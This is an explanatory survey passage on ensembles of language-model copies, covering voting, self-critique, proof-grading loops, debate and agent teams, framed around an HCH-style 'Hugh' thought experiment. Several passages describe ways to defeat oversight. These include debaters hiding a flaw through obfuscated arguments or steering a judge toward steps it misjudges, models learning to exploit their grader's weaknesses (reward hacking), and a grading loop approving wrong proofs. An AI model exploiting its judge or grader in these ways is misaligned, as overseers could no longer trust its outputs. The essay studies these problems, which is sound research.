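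No vote among these models could therefore score above 94.8 percent on these problems. The best single model scored 83.6 percent, so voting could in principle have added up to 11.2 percentage points. Both scores may be too low, because a program graded the answers, and Chen warns that such grading is sensitive to how the program extracts them. If the program can't read the form in which models usually write a particular correct answer, it marks them all wrong on that problem.

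Shared errors also depend on the question format. On a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. When Chen asked 79 questions from the same set without the answer options, there were ten that every model got wrong. With options to choose from, a large enough group of models will nearly always include one that guesses correctly.

The same problem affects a result in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5 percent. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answers but that voting can't recover them. However, if 15 models answered at random, at least one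 would be right on 98.7 percent of such questions, so the 98.4 percent is very weak evidence of the models' combined knowledge.

Manrique and colleagues also say that voting doesn't help, which is true only in comparison with the best model. The 15 models averaged 74.6 percent, and the vote beat 11 of them. With independent errors, a vote among 15 models of average accuracy would have been right about 98 percent of the time, so the actual vote achieved a little under half of the possible gain over the average. Voting is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, but anyone with a few hundred graded questions can find out and then use that model alone.

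Choosing a suitable model for each question could in theory beat both the vote and the best single model. Chen trained several programs to choose among 15 models, but the most successful scored only 90.6 percent, compared with 90.1 percent for the best single model. When GPT-5-mini chose instead, using a description of each model's strengths, it chose the best single model for every question.

### Finding the right answer and choosing it

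Voting is most useful when a problem has one right answer and many different wrong ones. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, in which a model works through a problem several times and returns the most common final answer. In their review of earlier work, Fortuna and Bertalanič say that this improves accuracy on reasoning tasks and that the gains grow with the number of agents.

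In one set of results from *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), about half of the problems that voting got right were ones the model solved less than half the time. Voting succeeded on these because the model's wrong answers were scattered. An imitator whose mistakes vary should benefit in the same way.

When models are sampled repeatedly, a right answer appears among the samples for many more questions than voting gets right. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured this gap for models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it word by word, and *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured it for three models on the same 150 questions.

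| Task | Source | Copies | Some copy is right | The vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama-3-8B | *When More Sampling Hurts* | Up to 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3.2-1B | *When More Sampling Hurts* | 256 | 88% | 45% |
| School mathematics, diffusion model | *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* | 32 | 96% | 79% |
| 150 questions, average of three models | *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* | 16 | 88% | 78% |

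The chance that at least one copy is right keeps rising with more copies, even if they only guess, while the vote's accuracy levels off. With a verifier that can recognise a right answer, a composition can be right as often as at least one copy is. Without a verifier, a designer might look for a better way to choose among the answers than voting. But in the test with 16 copies, no way of choosing could have corrected most of the vote's errors, because the right answer was present in only 43 percent of those cases.

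The gain from voting can also disappear when the baseline is a single run at temperature zero. *ScaleDiag* (2026) asked four models to find the right place to click in a screenshot. At least one of eight samples was right 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points more often than the single run. Choosing the most central of the eight clicks, the nearest equivalent of a vote, changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points.

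Choosing is especially hard when the task is to predict what a particular person would say, which is an imitator's task. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) tested this on people's stances. When the researchers had Gemini Flash propose varied answers, nearly four different ones per case, the right stance was among them 73 percent of the time. The model chose it in only 35 percent of those cases, not much better than picking one of four at random. With a method based on agreement, the right stance was among the answers only 34 percent of the time, but the method chose it in 81 percent of those cases. Both methods were right in only about a quarter of all cases.

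Agreement among copies can still show which answers to trust. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times, then sent the questions with the least agreement to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger and more expensive model. Choosing questions this way was 11 percentage points more accurate than spending the same budget on questions picked at random. Agreement is less useful when copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. In Hanabi, when one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player who had received a hint, three other copies made the same mistake 78 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.4-mini.

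### Attempts to make errors differ

A designer can try to make voters err on different questions by varying the model, the prompt or the way each voter works, but the measured gains are mostly small.

| Change | Test | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Five models of similar accuracy instead of copies of one | Fermi estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Error 6.6% lower than the average for teams of copies, but not clearly lower than for copies of the best of the five |
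| Three models of similar accuracy instead of three answers from the best model | Questions with known answers (Chen) | About 2.7 percentage points more accurate |
| Different Claude models instead of copies of Opus 5.5 | Hanabi, players who had received a hint (Beaumaster and Schrater) | All three observers wrong 7.5% of the time instead of 9.0% |
| A different method of estimation for each voter | Fermi estimates, five models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Error 4.6% lower, possibly by chance |
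| A temperature of 0.8 or 1.0 instead of 0.4 | Fermi estimates, four models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Error about 1% lower at most |
| Thirteen times as much text per answer | Hanabi, Opus 5.5 (Beaumaster and Schrater) | No gain: three copies still count as about 1.1 |

Mixing models helped most consistently, but only when the models were similarly accurate. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the majority vote was less accurate than the group's best member, by 10 percentage points on a hard question set and 2 points on an easier one, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones.

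Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five models, the team's error had a correlation of 0.98 with its members' average error and almost no relation to how strongly the members' errors were correlated. In this pool, replacing a weak member with a strong one mattered far more than finding one that made different errors.

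A designer who has graded examples can weigh models' accuracy against their shared errors. Turkmen and colleagues build a team one model at a time, adding the model whose votes give the most new information about the right answer. With the same number of calls, these teams consistently beat teams of the most accurate models on medical questions, general exam questions and film reviews.

None of this helps a composition made only of copies of Hugh. The copies can use different methods, but the evidence that this helps is weak. The 4.6 percent gain in the Fermi test came from giving each voter a different template for breaking down the estimate. That gain is no longer significant after correcting for the six prompt variants the researchers tried.

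In another variant, each model listed the factors in its estimate, and a program multiplied them. The team's average error was about half an order of magnitude higher than with an ordinary prompt. Fortuna and Bertalanič explain that the models chose the wrong factors, and that a product of several wrong numbers can be further from the truth than one wrong guess. Hugh's tree has the same weakness if he asks the wrong sub-questions.

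Outside information can reduce errors that adding more votes does not. Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to correct each model's general tendency to guess too high or too low. With this correction, the error of a team of 30 was 4.3 percent lower than a single copy's, compared with 1.5 percent lower without it. The correction couldn't fix errors specific to one question. Looking up facts for each question might fix those, but they did not test this.

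Copies should probably also vote before they see one another's answers. In the forecasting data that Beaumaster and Schrater analysed, pairs of forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than pairs with different training. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15 percent more often than pairs from different teams. The teams may not have formed at random, so the difference may have other causes. But if sharing forecasts caused it, a hundred copies of Hugh that used the same method separately would be a better jury than a hundred that had read one another's answers.

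## Experiments on self-criticism and debate

A copy can look for mistakes in another copy's answer, which doesn't happen in a vote. But critics also object to correct answers. Suppose a critic catches half of all wrong answers and wrongly flags a tenth of the right ones, and that revising the flagged answers fixes half of the wrong ones and spoils half of the right ones. If the solver is right 80 percent of the time, then out of 100 answers revision fixes 5 and spoils 4, so accuracy rises to 81 percent. If the solver is right 95 percent of the time, revision fixes 1.25 and spoils 4.75, so accuracy falls to 91.5 percent.

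More generally, if revision corrects a share w of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones, an accuracy of p becomes

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)w.

Gains and losses balance when p = w/(w + s), which in the example is 0.25/0.30, or about 83 percent. Revision helps solvers below that accuracy and harms solvers above it, and repeated rounds at the same rates move both groups toward 83 percent. As solvers improve, a critic's false alarms matter more than the errors it misses.

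### Seeing a fault and stating it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), compared how well a language model can write good answers, recognize flawed ones, and point out the flaws so that a person can see them. A model that is better at recognizing flawed answers than at writing good ones can improve its work by discarding its own bad answers. It is more worrying if a model is better at recognizing flaws than at pointing them out, because it then detects flaws that it doesn't report.

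As models grew, they got better at recognising flawed answers, but the flaws in their own answers may also have become subtler. Large models revised their answers better when shown a critique than when not. However, Saunders and colleagues say that picking the best of eight revisions made without a critique may have worked better still.

A year later, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues) found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). Some earlier successes had depended on such feedback, for example by telling the model which of its answers were wrong. The model then revises only wrong answers, so revision can hardly do harm.

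### Self-correction in recent models

Stav and colleagues tested five newer models on six benchmarks. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and revised it. On the harder reasoning questions, it wrote a critique before revising. It had no tools and no hint about whether its first answer was right. With all models pooled, revision significantly improved results on every benchmark, but the size of the gain varied widely.

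| Task and model | Right at first | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic constraints, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Logic constraints, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.0% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers, DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 14.1% | 2.4% | 47.0% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
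| Expert questions, multiple choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

(The middle columns are shares of all questions.)

In the logic task, the model has to set variables to true or false so that they meet all of the given conditions. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average and almost never made a correct answer wrong.

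On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku corrected about a fifth of its wrong answers but changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, gains and losses cancel out at a starting accuracy of 34 percent, which is almost exactly where Haiku started. On the expert questions, Haiku kept fewer than a quarter of its right answers, so its second answer was closer to a fresh guess than to a correction.

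Within the reasoning benchmark, tasks with easier-to-check answers gained more, with a correlation of 0.65, though other language models rated how easy each task was to check. When no answer is clearly right, a model may simply replace whatever it wrote. In the word game Codenames, Haiku changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell.

The baseline was the first answer, which took a half or a third as many calls. Stav and colleagues didn't test whether voting or longer reasoning would have made better use of the extra calls. They suspect that Gemini Pro gained less partly because it already corrects itself while reasoning. A model that imitates humans faithfully would correct itself less while reasoning.

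### A solver and a grader in a loop

The most ambitious use of self-criticism so far is in olympiad mathematics. One copy of the model writes a proof, a second grades it and lists the gaps, and the first revises it. These steps repeat until the grader accepts the proof. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal et al., 2026) compared several such loops on 30 difficult problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Publicly available models at the time couldn't reliably solve such problems in a single call.

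| Loop | Model | Amount of work | Estimated cost per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 20 rounds per run, up to 100 runs | About $370 | 24% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) | A specialist model | 64 proofs, each graded 64 times, for up to 16 rounds | Up to about $3,000 | 61.9% |
| Dang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Usually 4 proofs at a time, with separate checks of doubtful steps | About $31 | 67.1% |

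The models differ, so the scores alone don't show which loop is best. Dang and colleagues also ran their loop on Gemini 2.5 Pro. By expert grading it scored more than twice as high as Huang and Yang's on the same model, at about a ninth of the cost. (A system from Google DeepMind called Aletheia scored higher than all three, at a cost it didn't disclose.)

Huang and Yang's loop accepts a proof once the grader, usually the same model as the solver, has approved it five times in a row. In one evaluation, the loop accepted proofs for 28 of the 30 problems, but most of those proofs were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues call this a "cognitive well". Each revision removes whatever the grader flagged, until the grader finds no errors in a proof that is still wrong.

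In one case examined in detail, the solver admitted that it had no complete solution but said it had rigorously proved two partial results. The grader checked the partial results, found them sound and approved the whole submission. It accepted the same text in six of 20 further checks, but never accepted it when the admission was left out.

If each check has a 30 percent chance of approving a flawed proof, five independent checks in a row would all approve it about once in 400 tries. Running the loop 100 times, with 20 rounds each, gives a flawed proof many chances to pass. When Dang and colleagues ran this loop once on each problem, it accepted 15 proofs, and a grading program judged 14 of them correct. Rerunning the loop until something passed probably added mostly bad proofs, although the program is more lenient than the experts who graded the other evaluation. Hugh's search through 10,000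 drafts carries the same risk.

Their remedy is to test doubtful steps separately from the proof. When the loop stalls, a copy picks out statements that the proof depends on but doesn't establish, and writes each one and its opposite as separate problems. New copies that aren't shown the proof try to prove both. If they prove the opposite, the next solver is told that the approach was mistaken. If they prove the statement, the next solver can use it. In one geometry problem, the useful statement was that three particular points lie on one line, which reduced three lines in the problem to one.

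Dang and colleagues tested this step on 12 problems that the full loop had solved completely. Without the step but with the same number of tokens, the loop fell short of full marks on six problems, and scored only 0 or 1 point out of 7 on five of those. Because they chose problems that the full loop had solved, some decline was likely whatever they removed. Still, a drop from full marks to almost nothing at equal compute is better evidence for a composition than a comparison with one call. The model also had to find the splits itself, which few experiments on splitting tasks have required.

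Their grader is deliberately harsh. It approves 17 percent of flawed solutions and rejects 26 percent of good ones, while a grading program that can see a reference solution approves 32 percent and rejects 6 percent. The false alarms aren't ruinous because a rejected proof stays in the pool and the loop returns the best one it has found, so a false alarm mostly just adds another round. They should be ruinous when a revision replaces the original, as the opening example assumed. A designer who keeps both versions avoids much of the harm, provided something can tell which is better.

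### Auditing the points of disagreement

Systems usually choose between finished answers by voting, which fails when most copies share a mistake. Yang and colleagues propose a critic that reads the reasoning behind the votes, but only where it differs. Their system, AgentAuditor, splits each copy's reasoning into short steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, producing a tree that branches wherever the copies diverge. At each fork, an auditor model is given the steps the copies share and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the better-supported branch.

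In one example, several copies work out a school problem about pizzas. One branch uses a quantity for a different size of pizza, and another counts someone named Kate who isn't in the problem. Both texts read smoothly, but the errors are easy to spot when the two next steps are side by side.

Across four mathematics and knowledge tests and four ways of organising the copies, the auditor was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The gain comes from questions on which most copies were wrong but at least one was right. This table shows how often three methods reached the right answer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

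| Method | When the majority was right | When only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| A model that judges whole solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

These are the rates w and s again, with the majority's answer as the first draft. The auditor beats the vote if the minority is right on at least one question for every 24 on which the majority is right. The judge of whole solutions would beat the vote only if the minority were right more often than the majority. The auditor also used about 45 percent fewer tokens than that judge, because it read only the forks.

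The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on forks where they knew which branch led to the right answer. The gain on GSM8K was 3 to 4 points with the weakest model but less than one point with the strongest. The auditor can't help when every copy follows the same wrong path, because there is no fork to audit.

Training the auditor is a problem for a human model, because a developer who wants faithful imitation can't reward it for correct choices. But showing a person two steps side by side and asking which one follows requires no training, and such choices suited Bernstein and colleagues' crowd workers.

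### Debate and its guarantee

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, a contest in which two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may know much less than they do, picks the winner. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises their proof that if both sides play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE with a judge limited to polynomial time. HCH can solve the same class of problems, but it has to run the whole tree of sub-questions, while a debate follows only one branch.

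Suppose one copy of Hugh claims that the traffic report supports its conclusion because five chapters are all correct. Its opponent disputes chapter 4. The first copy then supports that chapter with eight smaller claims, and the opponent disputes the one about the counting stations. The judge needs to read only a few pages to see who is right. With five claims at each level, a tree ten levels deep has almost ten million claims at the bottom, but the judge checks just one of them. The judge will reject a false claim as long as the opponent can always find the false part beneath it.

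Sometimes the opponent can't. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes arguments in which exactly one of many steps is wrong, and neither debater can work out which one in any reasonable time. For example, take a number that is the product of two enormous primes, and a debater who claims that it is itself prime. The debater splits this into a million claims, each of which says that no divisor lies in a certain range up to the number's square root. Only one of them is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, since quick tests for primality exist, and still have to choose a range at random. (Here the judge could run the same test. The worry is about claims for which no such test exists.)

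Their reply is to have the second debater, the estimator, state how likely each step is to be true rather than find the flaw. If one of a million steps is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each step a probability of 999,999 in a million. Every estimate is then nearly right, so the first debater, the prover, cannot point to a step where the estimator is badly mistaken. The estimates also show that the argument is flawed, because together they imply that about one step is false. The prover can hide the flaw again by breaking a step down further, but this barely changes the estimates.

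This makes the honest debater's task harder. If a true argument depends on every one of a million steps, and nobody can efficiently tell it apart from the false one, the estimator has to treat both alike. An honest prover therefore needs arguments that still hold when each step is slightly uncertain.

The proofs also assume that the judge does the final check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may not, and states its guarantees in terms of how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake in doing it. If the judge is another copy of Hugh, a debater that knows his habits can steer the debate toward the kind of step he tends to misjudge.

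### Debates between copies of current models

In the early experiments, debate mostly helped judges who lacked information the debaters had. When debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, the judge was more accurate than with a single adviser, particularly because experimenters had the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage.

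Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used the harder setting and a fairer baseline. A model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer to a weaker model, which judged whether the answer was right. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. On the programming problems, adding a second adviser instead of a critic didn't raise the score as much.

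The first critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. The judges were no more likely to reject right answers. Unlike the critic in the opening example, these critics usually erred by approving wrong answers and rarely invented faults.

In all five pairings, the model was better at checking answers than at finding them. The models solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems but correctly classified 76 to 91 percent of proposed answers. A checker that approved every answer would have scored only as well as the solver, so these copies detected many of one another's errors. But this wasn't enough to help the judge. The critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection instead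 of taking the critic's word for it. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge ran its own check in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

Debate may help human judges more than it helps model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical developments, in three turns of at most 100 words each. They balanced their 507 human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

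About half of that rise only brought people up to the 50 percent they would have scored by guessing. A weighted vote among several people who had read the debate did better, at 65.3 percent, but discussing the debate afterwards did not improve the result. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, possibly by chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

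Carro and colleagues also gave some model judges a true belief about the debate topic and others a false one, then had them discuss the debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. Making three copies of Sonnet agree on a verdict lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Discussion among copies of the same model seems to favor whichever side has more members, so it is a poor substitute for a critic who checks one specific claim.

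Debate can also be used to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge model decides. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that debate training makes a model less likely to exploit its grader's weaknesses than ordinary training on a model's ratings does. They also cite work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. Whether or not that happens, this training moves a model away from imitating people.

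### Help that doesn't beat the helper

A judge who improves with a model's help may still do worse than the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent of the time after questioning a chatbot. The chatbot's first answers were right 75 percent of the time, so people would have done better by accepting them.

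Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a debate with one turn per side. Reading the arguments gave them no overall advantage. They did better when the model was wrong, but were less inclined to follow it in general. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in those answers even when they were wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) reports a similar result on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, while a majority vote of 20 runs of the model scored 37.7 percent. People's accuracy rose by 17 points where the model's answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong, so they mostly adopted good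 suggestions and seldom caught bad ones.

### When a copy can see what its twin missed

Copies of Hugh are all equally good judges, so they don't automatically meet Elasky and colleagues' condition that the critic be better than the judge. A copy can only be a better critic because of what it has read or how long it has spent on the material. On a short task, where every copy has read everything, the critic may have little advantage. On the traffic report, a copy that has spent 15 minutes on the counting stations knows far more about them than the Hugh at the top. He can learn from its objection if he checks the page it cites instead of taking its word.

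Criticism from Hugh's copies can also correct his slips but not his settled misconceptions. If he is wrong on 20 questions out of 100, and 8 of those errors follow from beliefs he would defend under questioning, his copies' criticism can't raise his score above 92. The critic in the opening example, which catches half of all errors, would then be catching 10 of his 12 slips and none of the misconceptions. Once those 10 are fixed, only 2 of the remaining 10 errors are slips, so a second round finds little to fix but can still raise false alarms.

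How well a critic does also depends on what it is asked. A twin who reads Hugh's finished verdict on the report, with its five chapters of sound figures, will probably be persuaded, as he was. If one twin instead gets only the statement "Chapters 2 and 4 count the same vehicles" and another gets its opposite, comparing two definitions is enough to settle which is true. Neither twin has to be cleverer than Hugh, but some copy first has to notice that his verdict depends on that statement.

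## Working systems: teams of agents against one agent

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a program, and uses the result to choose the next one. A single agent may work for hours, which makes it harder for a team to outperform than a model that gives one short answer. Several recent studies compare teams with a single agent, but they differ in what they hold equal between the two.

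### Six tasks and four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and a last step joins their outputs without checking them or taking a vote.
- Centralised: a manager hands out subtasks and checks the results.
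- Decentralised: the agents discuss the task over several rounds.
- Hybrid: a manager directs the work, and the workers also talk to one another.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered four tasks, and a later version added two. The table gives each team's success rate as a percentage change from the single agent's.

| Task | One agent succeeds | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
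| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

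Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second goes through company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations, and a manager can then combine their findings. A single agent has to do these tasks one at a time and tends to search too narrowly.

To craft a wall in Minecraft, a lone agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third did anything useful, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents also used up budget.

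Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb: adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The rule fitted 94 percent of the cases in the two added tasks. It is still uncertain, because the statistical term behind it is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six tasks. The rule also doesn't explain some results in the table. A single agent does equally well at financial analysis and on the command line, but a team helps enormously with the first and hardly at all with the second. Whether the work can be divided seems to matter more than how well a single agent does.

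Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in decentralised ones, 5.1-fold in hybrids and 4.4-fold under a manager. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' working records, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that failed grew far less, by a factor that the researchers put at about 1.1 to 1.3. On the first four tasks, one agent succeeded 46.6 percent of the time on average and an independent team 37.0 percent, which makes failure 1.18 times as common. The other three kinds of team succeeded 45 to 48 percent of the time, about as often as one agent.

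The budgets may also have been unequal. The researchers say every system had the same total for reasoning, about 4,800 tokens per attempt. But they also report that teams took 58 to 515 percent more turns than one agent, and describe this as 1.6 to 6.2 times the token budget. If the teams did use more tokens, part of their gain in finance came from extra compute, and their losses in Minecraft are worse than they look.

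### Equal tokens, equal calls

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require chaining several facts, giving each system the same limit on thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent and the best kind of team, a debate, averaged 38.0 percent. The single agent scored highest or was statistically tied for highest at every limit except the smallest, 100 tokens. There, teams did better, with the best averaging 37.0 percent against the single agent's 29.0 percent, but the models barely reason with so few tokens.

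Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem about information. If agents write their messages from a text that one agent could have read, the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the text does, so an ideal reader of the whole text does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models use long texts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a single agent loses track of what it has read. The theorem hardly weakens the case for HCH, which is meant to handle questions that no single copy has time to read up on. But it is a good reason not to split a question that one agent can comfortably handle in a single run.

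A small experiment in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows how much information agents can fail to share. Five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to choose among four candidates. Each copy saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate and two of six further facts that favoured the right one. One copy with all the facts chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time. Five copies that debated were right 18.2 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing but better than the 1 percent achieved by a vote among 30 separate answers, each based on a partial view. Every copy mentioned everything that it alone knew in only 6 percent of cases. When the experimenter replaced the messages with ones from unrelated questions, accuracy rose to 24.8 percent, so the real messages seem to have kept the copies on the wrong candidate.

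Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies, in which a team had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons. The team's lead disappeared in 53 of these when the baseline was a set of separate answers combined without discussion, usually by a vote. Most of those 53 leads had been small enough to be chance. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the collection doesn't show how often teams win in general.

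Other tests that control for compute find small differences in either direction. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent made the same number of model calls on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. The team succeeded 1.5 percentage points more often, a difference well within chance, and with two to three times the compute it only tied. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) is more favourable to teams. With up to about 20 times the compute of one answer, voting reached 68.7 percent, debate 70.0 percent, and a "mixture of agents", in which models rewrite one another's answers over several layers, 71.4 percent. The mixture used five different models, so its lead is weak evidence about teams made of copies of one model.

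### Ten teams of ten

The best results for teams come from tasks where a program can score every attempt. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 100 agents work for 12 hours each on problems such as speeding up code for graphics chips and turning a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. The agents worked alone, in ten teams of ten, or as one team of 100, and only the best result counted. Teams had no manager, only a forum where agents posted what they had tried and how it had scored.

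Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and their average advantage across all 12 was 27 percent. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers ran one. On the proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0.

A short calculation explains much of this. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts averages

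μ + σ × a(N),

where a(N) is the average highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and only 2.51 for a hundred. On a task in machine learning, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should reach about 82. Teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should reach about 92. The teams give up 90 of the 100 draws but lose little by it, because the later draws add so little. One team of 100 has a single draw and depends entirely on its average. Large teams also tend to settle on one approach. Even in a team of ten, six of eight teammates once resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes.

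Wang and colleagues also tested two of the harder baselines. On the same machine-learning task, running one agent for 12 hours instead of six raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents sharing a forum for six hours gained 5.4 points with the same compute. This is direct evidence that a team can improve on a longer single run, though it comes from one task. They also compared their teams, built on an open model with 27 billion parameters, with five runs of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price. The teams won on four of eight tasks.

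A manager made these teams worse. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and learned about one another's discoveries only through it. HCH has the same structure at every level, since Hugh's copies report to him and not to one another. The finance result suggests that this structure does no harm when the parts are separate lines of inquiry, but it could be a real handicap in a search for better solutions, where each discovery helps everyone.

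In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team and a lone agent, both using Claude Opus 5.5, tried to speed up software on an AI chip. After each had spent $300, the team had made the software 2.13 times as fast and the lone agent 1.65 times. In a second test, on Macs, the two were close at $200. The lone agent did better on the workload it had been tuning for, and the team did better on two it hadn't seen. With so few runs, neither result is strong evidence.

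All these tasks come with a verifier. Without one, someone would have to choose among the ten teams' results.

### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known classification of failures in teams of agents. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of teams at work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists several from the second group, including withholding information that other agents need, ignoring their contributions, and drifting away from the task.

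*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in teams of agents that made forecasts. In one, criticism from the other agents led the team to drop a correct minority view. In the other, the later stages of a chain produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. Each agent's step may look reasonable on its own, as the steps of Ought's workers did.

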